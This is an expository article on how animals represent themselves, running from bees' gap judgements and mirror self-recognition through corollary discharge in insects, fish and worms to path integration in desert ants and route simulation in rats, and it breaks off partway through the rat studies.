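# Self-models and self-awareness in animals

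## What it means for an animal to represent itself

Animals keep track of themselves as well as their surroundings. A flying insect has to allow for the width of its wings, and a foraging rat has to know how far it has come from its nest. Self-awareness is a stronger notion, which requires an animal to be aware of itself as itself. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers study both in animals as different as worms, bees, fish, crows and apes, and much of their disagreement is about where keeping track of oneself ends and self-awareness begins.

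In the seventeenth century, John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that "can consider it self as it self" at different times and places. Many later writers took self-awareness to be a single capacity that humans have and nearly all other animals lack. In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher David DeGrazia argues instead that there are several kinds of self-awareness and that some of them are widespread among animals.

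### A bee, a chimpanzee and a person

Bumblebees from one colony vary greatly in size, so a gap that suits one worker is too narrow for another. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, placed a wall with a slot across a tunnel that bees used on their way to food. They filmed about 400 flights through slots 20 to 60 millimetres wide. The bees swung from side to side in front of the slot, for longer when it was tight, and flew through slots narrower than their wingspan by turning partly or wholly sideways. How far a bee turned depended on the width of the slot relative to its own wingspan.

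Something in the bee must therefore vary with its size, but this need not be a measurement of its body. When a bee slides sideways at speed *v*, an edge straight ahead at distance *d* drifts across its eye at an angular speed *ω* of about *v*/*d*, so the distance is about *v*/*ω*. The width of the slot is roughly that distance times the angle between its two edges. The unit of this width depends on the unit the bee's nervous system uses for *v*. Ravi and colleagues suggest that experience during development may set the unit of speed to wingspans per second. The bee would then measure the slot in wingspans without keeping a separate record of its own width. Giurfa and Luyat (2021) comment in *Gap affordance judgments in bumblebees* that small bumblebees fly faster than large ones, which already ties the motion they see to their body size. The paper leaves open whether bees are aware of their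 own size.

*The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, describes how chimpanzees reacted to ten days with a full-length mirror in an experiment that Gallup published in 1970. At first the animals made social displays, as if they had met another chimpanzee. After a few days they started using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies that they could not otherwise see. To pick its teeth in front of a mirror, a chimpanzee has to connect an image outside its body with a mouth that it can feel but not see. The reflection could well be another chimpanzee, so the animal faces a problem that a bee does not have with the signals from its own wings, which could not belong to another bee.

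A person trying to read a distant house number may hesitate between a 3 and an 8. Being unsure is enough to make her hesitate, but to notice that she is unsure, she has to represent a state of her own mind, rather than a feature of the sign or a part of her body. Once she has noticed, she can walk closer, ask someone, or say that she does not know.

### The terms

A world model is the set of internal states an animal uses to track and predict its surroundings. The self-model is the part that tracks the animal itself, such as its body, movements, position or abilities. Neither term implies awareness or a picture in the head. A self-model can be very partial, so an animal might track its position in great detail but have no information about how it looks.

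Implicit self-related information concerns the animal and guides its action, but nothing inside the animal represents the animal as a subject. The clearest example is the bee measuring a slot in wingspans. Just as someone who says that it is raining usually means that it is raining here, without having to mention the place, an animal can see a wall as "ahead" without representing itself.

An explicit self-representation is an internal state that stands for the animal itself and that the animal can combine with different kinds of information about itself. The philosopher John Perry's best-known example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017), shows what such a state adds. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He knew that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped looking only when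 he realised that he was that shopper. An animal without language cannot report such a realisation, but its behaviour may change in a similar way when it begins to treat a fact about some body as a fact about its own body. Researchers dispute whether an animal's model of its body counts as explicit in this sense.

Mirror self-recognition means treating a reflection as an image of one's own body. The usual evidence is the mark test, in which researchers give an animal a mark that it can see only in the mirror, then watch whether it reaches for the mark on its own body. Reflective self-awareness, or self-consciousness, is awareness of oneself as the one who has certain states, such as perceptions, memories or thoughts. The person with the house number has it. It is less clear whether the chimpanzee does, because matching an image to a body may not require thinking of oneself as the one who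 sees and feels.

### Why experience is a separate question

Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences that feel like something, whether or not the animal reflects on them. An animal can have such experiences without the abilities above, or have those abilities without such experiences.

An animal can use information without experiencing it. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can use visual information from that area to guide their actions. On the standard interpretation, they have no conscious experience of the objects there. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) describes a similar case in monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. When trained to report whether a stimulus is present, these monkeys report that it is absent, but they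 still act on it in forced-choice tasks. If sight can guide action in this way, so could information about one's own wingspan, so the bee's manoeuvre does not prove that flying through the slot feels like anything to the bee.

Experience may also occur without self-awareness. DeGrazia asks readers to suppose that a newborn can feel pain before she has any notion of herself. She would feel the pain without being aware that she, as a distinct being, was feeling it. If that is possible, an animal that fails every test of self-recognition may still suffer.

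Higher-order theories of consciousness do not separate self-awareness from experience so cleanly. On these theories, a mental state is conscious only when its subject represents itself, in the right way, as being in that state, so experience requires a kind of self-awareness. The claim that reflective self-awareness in the full sense requires experience is less controversial, since such self-awareness is itself a form of awareness. Experiments, however, record what an animal does with information about itself, and deciding whether experience accompanies the behaviour takes further argument.

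### How others have divided self-awareness

The American psychologist James Gibson held that perception always carries information about the perceiver as well as the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces his examples, which come mostly from vision. As an animal moves, the scene streams outward from the point it is heading for, so the flow shows which way it is going. Its nose shifts faster against the background than anything else in view, and its limbs, unlike a stone, cannot shrink below a certain visual size. In 1988 Ulric Neisser, another American psychologist, used the name "ecological self" for the self that an individual perceives directly in relation to its physical surroundings. The chapter *The ecological self in historical context* (2010) links his idea to a longer line of research on how people experience their bodies. Neisser listed four other selves. The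 interpersonal self arises from signals of emotional rapport with others, the extended self from memory and anticipation, and the private self from the discovery that one's experiences are one's own. The conceptual self draws on socially based assumptions about human nature and about oneself.

In *Self-Awareness* (2011), the psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes being conscious, which means attending to the environment, from being self-aware, which means attending to oneself. A self-aware individual may attend to public features, such as appearance and behaviour, or to private ones that others cannot observe, such as emotions. Morin's highest level is meta-self-awareness, the awareness that one is self-aware.

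DeGrazia distinguishes four types of self-awareness. Bodily agential self-awareness is awareness of one's body as one's own, the thing one feels with and directly controls. Social self-awareness is awareness of one's position in relationships, and introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states. Narrative identity is the sense of one's life as something like a story, with memories, priorities and plans.

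Birch and colleagues treat selfhood as one of five dimensions along which animals' conscious experience varies, and distinguish three grades of selfhood. At the lowest grade, an animal registers some experiences as coming from its own body and others as coming from the outside world. At the middle grade, it is aware of its own body as a persisting object, and they think an animal plausibly needs this awareness in order to pass the mark test. At the highest grade, it is aware that it is the one who has its experiences, that it goes on existing from one experience to the next, and that others have experiences of their own.

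| What the animal represents | Neisser, after Gibson | Morin | DeGrazia | Birch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its body and movements as distinct from the surroundings | Ecological self | No separate level | Bodily agential self-awareness | Lowest grade of selfhood |
| Its body as a lasting object, including its looks | No separate self | Public self-awareness | Bodily agential self-awareness | Middle grade of selfhood |
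| Its place among others | Interpersonal self | No separate level | Social self-awareness | No counterpart |
| Its own mental states | Private self | Private self-awareness | Introspective awareness | Highest grade of selfhood |
| Its past, future and character | Extended and conceptual selves | No separate level | Narrative identity | A separate dimension, integration across time |
| Its own self-awareness | No counterpart | Meta-self-awareness | No counterpart | No counterpart |

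The rows match only roughly, and the differences matter when researchers ask which animals have which capacities. DeGrazia's bodily type is more demanding than the lowest grade in Birch and colleagues' scheme because it requires an animal to have an integrated internal model of itself within a wider world. He still ascribes it to at least reptiles, birds and mammals, and thinks it is possible in insects.

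The accounts differ most in the row on mental states. DeGrazia suspects that introspective awareness is very widespread, because he thinks an animal that is aware of itself as a distinct being with feelings will ordinarily also be aware of having those feelings when they occur. Birch and colleagues find very little evidence that any nonhuman animal reaches their highest grade. That grade requires something closer to mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states to others, applied to the animal's own mind. So DeGrazia and Birch's group can agree about every experiment and still disagree about how common awareness of one's own mind is.

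*A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) replaces the ladder with the pattern theory of self, which the philosopher Shaun Gallagher introduced in 2013. On this theory, a self is a pattern of interrelated features, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own. The paper lists nine: bodily processes, minimal experience (a point of view, with a sense of owning and controlling one's body), emotion, relations with others, cognitive elements (such as self-recognition), reflection, narrative, engagement with tools and belongings, and social norms. Each comes in degrees, and a species can be strong in one and weak in another. Octopuses, for instance, might show little of the social features but a good deal of engagement with tools.

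The list of nine features guards against ranking animals by their likeness to humans, and it includes features that the other schemes leave out. But it gives no rule for deciding when an animal has a given feature. The group also pairs its bodily processes, including the distinction between self and non-self, with what Birch and colleagues call perceptual richness, meaning how detailed an animal's conscious perception is. Birch and colleagues put the self–other distinction under selfhood instead. Some of the animal evidence is weak as well. The group cites New Caledonian crows that modify tools as a case of reflection, but a crow could shape a hook well without considering its own desires.

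### Four questions to ask of any ability

Some channels carry information only about the animal itself. Proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, is one, and memory of one's own experiences is usually thought to be another. An animal can act on this information without working out whom it concerns. A reflection, a scent or a recorded sound may come from another individual, so an animal that uses it correctly has either worked out whose it is or found a way to respond correctly without doing so.

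A state that represents the body should also be able to misrepresent it. In the rubber-hand illusion, people watch a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hidden hand in time with it, and they come to feel the touch on the rubber hand. Their model of the body then includes an object that is not part of it. Mistakes in behaviour are harder to interpret. Ravi and colleagues' bees struck the edges with their wings in about 40 per cent of flights through slots as wide as their wingspan, but they may have misjudged the slot or flown clumsily through a tight space, without any error in whatever internal state corresponds to their size.

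The case that an animal has a state that stands for itself is stronger if the animal can put the same information about its body to new uses. In a 1973 experiment that DeGrazia describes, surgical rewiring of a frog's brain reversed left and right when the frog struck at prey, but the frog still went around barriers correctly. Each task evidently used its own visual pathway. Information about the body could also be limited to one task, such as squeezing through gaps.

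The last question is whether the animal represents that it has the information. An animal may remember where food lies without being aware that it remembers. A monkey that skips a difficult trial may be responding to its own lack of confidence, or it may have learned that trials with certain kinds of pictures seldom earn a reward. Both explanations can predict the same choices, so telling them apart requires a test for which their predictions differ.

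## Telling self-caused sensations from outside events

When a worm crawls, the ground rubs against its skin and excites many touch receptors. A similar touch from outside would make the worm pull back, but it does not recoil from its own crawling. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, takes this example from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who concluded that even a worm's simple nervous system discounts the touch caused by its own movement. He argued that a moving animal constantly stimulates its own senses, and would keep setting off its own reflexes if its nervous system could not distinguish this stimulation from that caused by outside events.

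Biologists call sensory change caused by the animal's own action reafference, and sensory change with an outside cause exafference. Receptors cannot distinguish the two, as Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) point out in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, so the separation has to happen further inside the nervous system. For example, if the image of a beetle slides 20 degrees to the left across an animal's eye, the beetle may have moved 20 degrees to the left, the eye may have turned 20 degrees to the right, or the eye may have turned 30 degrees to the right while the beetle moved 10 degrees the same way.

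### The reafference principle

When a fly sees its whole surroundings sweep to the right, it turns right to follow them. This reflex, the optomotor response, keeps the fly on course, because such a sweep often means that something has pushed the fly to the left. But the surroundings also sweep right when the fly turns left on its own. The reflex should then turn the fly back, yet flies can turn freely.

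In 1950 the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed left and right in its vision, and fixed the head in place with wax. Once the fly began to move in either direction, it kept circling. In darkness it moved more or less normally. If flies switched off the reflex that turns them to follow a moving scene whenever they moved themselves, reversing the fly's vision would have made no difference.

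Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that a higher centre sends a command to the muscles and, at the same time, a copy of it, the efference copy, to the sensory centres. The copy serves as a prediction of the sensory change that the movement should produce, such as the shift of an image. The sensory centres subtract the predicted change, *p*, from the actual change, *s*, and only the residual, *r* = *s* − *p*, goes on to guide behaviour.

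If an animal turns 30 degrees to the right, its nervous system predicts that everything in view will shift 30 degrees to the left. If an object moves 10 degrees to the right during the turn, its image shifts only 20 degrees to the left. The residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted shifts, is 10 degrees to the right, matching the object's own movement. The stationary background shifts as predicted and leaves no residual.

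| Situation | Actual shift | Predicted shift | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal turns 30° right, scene stays still | −30° | −30° | 0° |
| Animal turns 30° right, object moves 10° right | −20° | −30° | +10° |
| Animal stays still, object moves 10° right | +10° | 0° | +10° |
| Command is for 30° right, but animal turns only 20°; scene stays still | −20° | −30° | +10° |
| Animal with inverted head turns 30° right, scene stays still | +30° | −30° | +60° |

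The last row explains why the flies circle. With the head upside down, the scene seems to sweep in the same direction as the turn, so subtracting the prediction enlarges the signal, leaving a residual twice the size of the turn. The optomotor response then turns the fly further to the right. In the row above, the turn falls short and leaves the same residual as if the surroundings had moved, so the subtraction alone cannot distinguish between the two.

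In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry, working independently, rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other. The fish circled much as the flies had. Sperry then removed the organs of balance or various parts of the brain, but the circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, that received signals from the rotated eye. He coined the term corollary discharge for the internal signal that accompanies a motor command. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but corollary discharge is broader. It covers any internal signal that carries information about the animal's current action to sensory areas, whether the signal cancels, weakens or strengthens their response.

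An animal needs more than a copy of its motor command to predict what the command will do. When a fish stops beating its tail, it keeps gliding, and water still flows past its lateral line, the system of flow sensors on its body. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, cite recordings from zebrafish in which the corollary discharge continues into the glide, after the muscles have stopped. They infer that the system must account for the fish's body and surroundings, including the inertia that carries the fish forward.

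### A cricket's song and a fish's electric pulse

A corollary discharge is hard to detect because a moving animal also feels its own movement. Crayfish have visual neurons that respond to moving objects but stop firing while the crayfish moves its eyes. They also stop firing when an experimenter moves the eyes, with no command from the crayfish, so feedback from the moving eye could explain both effects. To isolate a corollary discharge, researchers block the movement but leave the command intact, for example by paralysing the muscles. If sensory processing still changes whenever the animal issues the command, the cause must lie within the nervous system.

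A male cricket sings by rubbing his forewings together. His ears are on his front legs, so he hears his chirps at full strength, about 100 decibels at close range. Poulet and Hedwig, in *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket* (2003), used a drug to make crickets sing while they recorded from inside two auditory neurons that send signals to the brain. Some of the crickets had lost one forewing and sang silently. In others, the researchers isolated the nerve centres that control singing, which then produced the commands for song without any movement or sound. Small inhibitory voltage changes still occurred in time with the commands in four out of five recordings from each type of neuron.

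Poulet and Hedwig then played loud artificial song to the silent singers. Between chirps, the neuron tuned to the pitch of cricket song fired about five spikes per sound, at a rate of 337 per second. During chirps it fired only one or two, at 97 per second. This inhibition was strongest at the point in the wing cycle when the cricket's own sound would normally excite the neuron most. In crickets singing aloud, the neuron still fired in time with the song, so the inhibition does not make them deaf to their own singing. It probably helps them hear in the pauses between chirps. Crickets that had just heard a loud imitation of their song responded to a quieter sound with 21 per cent fewer spikes, and inhibition during the chirp should reduce this loss of sensitivity.

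In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, Poulet and Hedwig (2006) traced the inhibition to a single neuron. It receives the song rhythm from the nerve centre that drives the wings, but plays no part in producing the song. When the researchers activated this neuron, the auditory neurons responded less to sound, and when they silenced it during singing, the inhibition disappeared. Singing also stirs the air around the hairs at the rear of the cricket's body, which detect the draught from an approaching predator. Schöneich and Hedwig (2014), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that singing also inhibits two of the neurons in the escape pathway these hairs feed, through a separate route from the one that inhibits the auditory neurons.

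The loudspeaker experiment also shows that the hearing filter is crude. The neuron responded weakly to outside sounds because they coincided with the chirp. The circuit reduces hearing for a set period rather than subtracting a predicted sound, so it would also muffle a rival's chirp during that period.

Mormyrids, a family of African fish that produce weak electric pulses, filter their own pulses differently in two sensory pathways. In the pathway that detects the pulses of other fish, the fish's own pulse is noise, and a corollary discharge blocks the response to it. In the pathway for sensing nearby objects, which distort the fish's own electric field, the same pulse is the useful signal, and a corollary discharge strengthens responses that arrive about 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command to produce the pulse.

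A third pathway detects the faint electric fields of prey. Each pulse the fish gives off disturbs the pathway's receptors for about a tenth of a second, and blocking the pathway for that long would hide the prey. Fukutomi and Carlson describe how Curtis Bell found that this pathway instead subtracts the predicted effect of the pulse. He paralysed the fish so that it still issued commands but gave off no pulses, and delivered an artificial pulse with every command. A neuron in the first relay station of the pathway responded strongly at first, but within several minutes it hardly responded at all. When Bell turned the artificial pulse off, the neuron began to respond to the command alone, with roughly an upside-down version of its original response to the pulse. This "negative image" faded over time, as expected if the prediction keeps adjusting to the current effects of the fish's commands.

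### Motor signals in flies and worms

For decades after 1950, researchers could not directly study the neurons behind the fly's optomotor response. Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon (2015), in *Cellular evidence for efference copy in Drosophila visuomotor processing*, recorded from visual neurons in fruit flies during rapid flight turns and found that signals linked to the turn reach these neurons. The neurons include the HS cells, which respond when the whole scene rotates horizontally. A left turn makes the scene rotate clockwise, which excites the HS cells on the right side of the brain. During such a turn, the motor signal shifts their voltage in the opposite direction, at the right moment to cancel the visual response.

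According to *Quantitative Predictions Orchestrate Visual Signaling in Drosophila*, the motor signals silence the response to rotation about one axis but preserve sensitivity to rotation about others, so a turning fly should still be able to detect that a gust has tipped it. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* gives a reason for cancelling so early in the pathway. An HS cell can signal only within a limited range of voltages, so if the fly's own turn had already driven the cell to its limit, it could not register a further disturbance.

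Fenk, Kim and Maimon (2021), in *Suppression of motion vision during course-changing, but not course-stabilizing, navigational turns*, tested whether every turn a fly makes produces a motor signal that suppresses its motion vision. They held flies in place with their wings free to beat and showed them a disc that expanded as if about to hit them. In 211 trials with nine flies, the more sharply the fly steered away, the further the voltage of the HS cell dropped (a correlation of 0.8). But when the scene rotated briefly and the fly turned to follow it, the motor signal was weak or absent. This makes sense because a fly correcting its course needs the image motion that the signal would suppress.

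Fischer and Schnell (2022), in *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, found that only some HS cells were inhibited during a fly's escape turns, and that these cells were inhibited whether the fly turned left or right. Exactly subtracting the visual effect of a turn would require opposite signals for the two directions.

Even in proprioception, animals must tell self-caused sensations from outside events, since a leg may bend because the animal moved it or because something pushed it. Dallmann, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Selective presynaptic inhibition of leg proprioception in behaving Drosophila*, recorded from sensory neurons in a fly's front leg while the fly walked and groomed on a floating ball. They used earlier recordings, made while a device moved the leg, to predict how the neurons should respond to each movement. Neurons that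 encode joint angle matched the prediction closely, with a median correlation of 0.91. For neurons that encode joint movement, the correlation was 0.64 when flies moved their own legs and 0.86 when a platform moved the leg for them. The movement signals were largely missing during walking and grooming. They returned when the researchers replayed natural walking movements to a passive leg, so the speed of the movement does not explain their absence.

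Dallmann and colleagues also used a map of every connection in the fly's nerve cord to show that most of the inhibitory input to the movement-sensing neurons comes from one small group of cells. One of these cells supplies 57 per cent of all the input to the movement-sensing neurons. It receives most of its own input from neurons that descend from the brain, some of which drive walking and grooming. The group was active when the fly moved its leg and nearly silent when the platform moved the leg. The benefit to the fly is uncertain, since switching the cells off did not change how tethered flies moved their legs.

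In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a neuron called RIA combines information about the worm's own movement with information from its senses. The review *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes three compartments in RIA's long fibre that act independently. Two receive signals from motor neurons about whether the head is bending up towards the back or down towards the belly, and the third receives signals from the senses. If an odour grows stronger as the head swings towards the back, its source must lie on that side, and the worm can bend further that way. The worm needs the motor signal to interpret the smell, so the signal is not merely something to cancel.

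*An epifluorescence microscope design for naturalistic behavior and cellular activity* (2026) reports recordings from the two motor compartments in freely moving worms. Activity in one peaked when the head was bent furthest towards the belly, and activity in the other when it was bent furthest towards the back. These peaks come later than those of the motor neurons themselves, which should be most active while the head is still bending. An earlier review, *Neuronal sub-compartmentalization*, reports that disrupting the separate signals changes how far the worm bends its head, so they contribute to steering. Other animals add up information about their own movements to estimate their position, which is known as path integration.

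### Animals without a known corollary discharge

Merker treated self-caused stimulation as a problem that comes with moving. Jékely and colleagues also treat it as a resource, one that organisms used before circuits evolved to filter it. A bacterium swims to detect whether a chemical is getting stronger. A sponge stays in place but pumps water through its body, and cells with sensory hairs appear to detect when the flow weakens, which can trigger a contraction that expels the blockage.

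Reafference, or sensation caused by an animal's own actions, can be divided into two kinds. Translocational reafference arises when an animal moves relative to something around it, such as water, light or the pull of gravity. Deformational reafference arises when an animal changes shape, as when a contracting muscle stretches a sensor. Both can occur together when an animal feels an object by pressing against it.

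Gravity sensing is their main example of translocational reafference. Many animals have statocysts, small organs in which a dense grain shifts as the body tilts and presses on sensory cells. A jellyfish has several around the rim of its bell, which together register a tilt in any direction. A comb jelly has only one, and when the animal tilts, the grain presses unevenly on four groups of beating hairs. The hairs beat faster or slower in response, and the change spreads to the swimming plates, which bring the body upright. *Trichoplax*, a flat marine animal about a millimetre across, has no nerves or muscles. Cells along its edge each contain a crystal one to three thousandths of a millimetre wide, and individuals without these cells cannot climb a tilted surface.

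The grains in a jellyfish's statocysts shift in the same way whether it tilts because it swam unevenly or because a wave tipped it. Righting the body is useful in both cases, so the jellyfish does not need to tell them apart. Some animals avoid self-caused stimulation through the shape of their bodies alone, without using a copy of a motor command. When the larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* swims, the water flowing around it is still at one point at the front of its head. Some of its flow sensors sit there, so they should pick up little of the current the larva makes and respond better to flow from elsewhere.

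Researchers have found corollary discharges in many bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, such as worms, insects and vertebrates. They have found none in sponges, comb jellies, placozoans (the group that includes *Trichoplax*) or cnidarians such as jellyfish. Jékely and colleagues suggest that an animal with a few routine movements may not need a signal for which one it is making, because the sensory effects are always much the same. Alternatively, the signals may exist but have gone unnoticed, in which case they would look first in swimming jellyfish, near the statocysts or the well-developed eyes of box jellyfish. The second explanation should be taken seriously, since the detailed recordings come from a few species that are convenient to study. Even the evidence for muscle stretch sensors in cnidarians is uncertain.

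Jékely and colleagues introduce the term body-self for what such animals already have, a form of organisation in which reafference links action, sensing and body shape so that many cells act and sense as one unit. Animals can have a body-self to different degrees, and sponges may have a partial one. A body-self requires neither a brain nor an internal representation of the animal, so the term describes only how an animal is built.

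### What a filter has to store

Jékely and colleagues go further, writing that the nervous system of an animal with corollary discharge contains "an active neuronal marking of the distinction between *self* and *other*". This is fair if it means that the nervous system responds differently to a touch that the animal caused and one that it did not. But the calculation behind this difference can be as simple as predicting a shift of −30 degrees and subtracting it, as in the example of the 30-degree turn. It doesn't use facts about the animal that made the turn, such as its size, its past or even its existence.

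The recorded circuits are also poor at distinguishing self from other. Bell's fish came to ignore a pulse from an electrode because it reliably followed the command, although the pulse did not come from the fish's body. When flies turn to follow a moving scene, they cause much of the image motion they see, but their HS cells receive little or no motor signal. When Dallmann and colleagues' flies groomed with their hind legs, the movement sometimes shifted a front leg, and the sensors in that leg responded as they did when the platform moved it. The response was reafference, since the fly had caused it, but the filter for the front leg evidently depends on commands to that leg. Each filter handles one kind of signal for one task. The filters are good evidence of implicit self-related information, but whether such a filter is also a minimal form of self-representation depends on how much one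 requires of a representation.

Human studies give the self-other reading more support. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, report that the hearing areas of the brain respond less when people speak than when they listen to a recording of the same speech. The reduction disappears if researchers distort the sound as the person speaks, so the corollary discharge carries a fairly precise prediction of the speaker's voice. In more than a dozen studies, people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it showed a smaller reduction. A long-standing proposal is that some patients hear voices because their brains fail to mark inner speech as self-produced.

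If the proposal is right, corollary discharge helps people recognise their thoughts as their own. But a patient who attributes a voice to someone else already has a conception of herself and of other people, to which the missing signal would normally contribute. According to Whitford and Ford, corollary discharge in crickets and roundworms mainly filters sensation and holds back reflexes, which an animal can do without attributing a sound or a touch to anyone.

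## Tracking one's own position and simulating routes

Path integration lets an animal keep track of where it is relative to its starting point, even with no landmarks in view. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* depend on it. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes foragers that travel more than a hundred metres from their nest across North African salt pans, which have almost no features to steer by. However much an ant has wandered in search of food, it runs home in a nearly straight line.

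### Summing a journey

The calculation needs a direction and a distance for each stretch of the journey. Suppose an animal covers a distance *d*₁ at an angle *θ*₁, then *d*₂ at *θ*₂, and so on, with angles measured anticlockwise from east. Its position relative to the start is then:

*x* = *d*₁ cos *θ*₁ + *d*₂ cos *θ*₂ + …

*y* = *d*₁ sin *θ*₁ + *d*₂ sin *θ*₂ + …

The home vector points from the animal back to the start. If the animal is at (*x*, *y*) relative to the start, its home vector is (−*x*, −*y*), with length √(*x*² + *y*²). If an ant walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, its position is (3, 4) and its home vector is (−3, −4). The nest is √(9 + 16) = 5 metres away, about 37 degrees west of due south. The ant needs only the running totals *x* and *y*, so it can forget where it turned.

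*Cataglyphis* ants get their direction from skylight, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind. They get distance mainly from their strides, and partly from how the ground moves past their eyes. Each measurement is slightly off, so *A Vector-Based Computational Model of Multimodal Insect Learning Walks* adds a small error to every step of its simulated insect. These errors accumulate over a long journey. A real ant that doesn't find its nest at the end of its run home searches back and forth around the place where the run ended.

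The home vector can also be completely wrong. Voegeli and colleagues recount that when researchers carried ants from a feeder to the ants' own nest entrance, the ants did not go in, even though the nest's smell was there and nestmates were rushing in and out. They ran off in the direction that would have led home from the feeder. An ant's home vector returns to zero only once the ant is inside the nest, so these ants had a mistaken record of their own position and acted on it.

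### A heading signal in the fly brain

The central complex, a group of connected regions in the middle of the insect brain, tracks the direction an insect is facing. One region, the ellipsoid body, forms a ring in fruit flies. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a floating ball inside a curved screen. When the fly turned the ball, the scene on the screen turned too. They watched cells that each cover one wedge of the ring, using a protein that glows more brightly in active neurons. A single patch of activity formed on the ring and moved around it as the fly turned.

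The patch appears to represent the fly's heading rather than the scene itself. When the researchers replaced a single stripe with a scene that had many features, there was still one patch of about the same width. When there were two identical stripes on opposite sides, the patch locked on to one of them. The part of the ring that corresponded to a given direction also differed from fly to fly, which suggests that each fly's brain sets its own frame of reference for heading.

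In complete darkness the patch still followed the fly's turns, but its error grew with time. When a fly stood still in the dark, its brain retained the heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds. Even if the activity had faded, a patch reappeared in the correct wedges when the fly started walking again. Landmarks usually took priority over the fly's own movements. When the stripe jumped to a new position, the patch moved to match it, though sometimes slowly.

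Other work explains how the patch moves without landmarks. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second population of neurons that signal how fast the fly is turning and push the patch around the ring. According to *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017), one group of these neurons shifts the patch clockwise and another anticlockwise. Stimulating them moved the heading signal in predictable ways, and without them it did not follow the fly properly in the dark.

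The heading signal is a self-model because it lasts when its inputs stop and changes with the animal's own movements, but it is a narrow one because it covers only heading. Seelig and Jayaraman did not know where the brain adds information about distance, though a later computational model by Stone and colleagues places all of path integration in the central complex. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue from the functions of this region that insects have experiences, but a direction signal could work the same way without any experience.

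### Ants on stilts

In 2006 a team from Ulm and Zürich tested whether desert ants measure distance by their strides. The researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder along a narrow metal channel. They caught ants at the feeder and changed the length of their legs, either gluing on pig bristles as stilts or cutting the legs to stumps. They then gave each ant a piece of food and let it walk home along a parallel channel. An ant that reaches the place where it expects the nest begins to pace back and forth, and the researchers measured the distance to the middle of this search. They returned the ants to the nest and tested them again on a later day, after the ants had walked to the feeder on their altered legs.

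| Legs | Average stride | Search centre, legs changed at the feeder | Search centre, same altered legs both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.20 m (legs unchanged) | Not applicable |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Each figure for the search centre is the median of 25 ants. An ant that takes as many strides home as it took on the way out covers the outward distance multiplied by the ratio of its new stride length to its old one. When its legs are the same length in both directions, the ratio is 1, which explains why the ants were accurate again in the second test.

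Ants do not seem to measure distance by effort, because they judge it accurately whatever load they carry. They do not seem to go by time either, because the ants on stilts walked slightly more slowly than normal ants, so going by time would have made them stop short.

Stride length predicts the direction of the errors better than their size. Based on the average strides in the table, ants on stilts should search at about 11.4 metres and ants on stumps at 6.6 metres. In a follow-up, the researchers corrected for body size and stride rate, which raised the predicted overshoot on stilts to about 32 per cent, but the ants overshot by 50 per cent. Ants on stumps also erred by more than predicted. The view of the ground may explain part of the gap, since the ground appears to slide past more slowly when the eyes are higher up, but in earlier work this view contributed under 8 per cent to the distance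 estimate.

The ants' estimate therefore depends on a value for their own stride, and a change in their bodies can make that value wrong. The value need not be a length. An ant could store the total from its outward trip in units of its own strides, then run until it reaches that total again. It could do this without a separate record of its stride length, just as a bee can measure a slot in wingspans without a record of its wingspan. The accurate searches in the second test do not show that the ants had learned the length of their new legs, because the outward trip had already given them a new total.

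### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

An animal can track its present position by path integration. Rats can also represent positions they do not occupy. At a junction in a maze, a rat may pause and move its head back and forth between the options, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) damaged the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation, and found that rats then chose less accurately in a task where the reward's location changed repeatedly.

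A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can decode which place their activity represents. Hills and Butterfill (2015), in *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness*, describe recordings in which Adam Johnson and David Redish found that, at a choice point, the decoded place moved ahead of the rat, down one possible route at a time. Reward centres of the brain became active at the end of these sweeps. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, note that the sweeps occur early in learning and disappear soon afterwards, as the choice becomes a habit.

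A sweep along a familiar arm might be only a memory of an earlier run. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, tested this in an open arena two metres across with 36 wells. Four rats alternated between searching for chocolate in an unpredictable well and returning to a "home" well that changed each day. While a rat sat still, its place cells often fired in sequences that lasted about a tenth of a second and traced a path 40 centimetres to two metres long.

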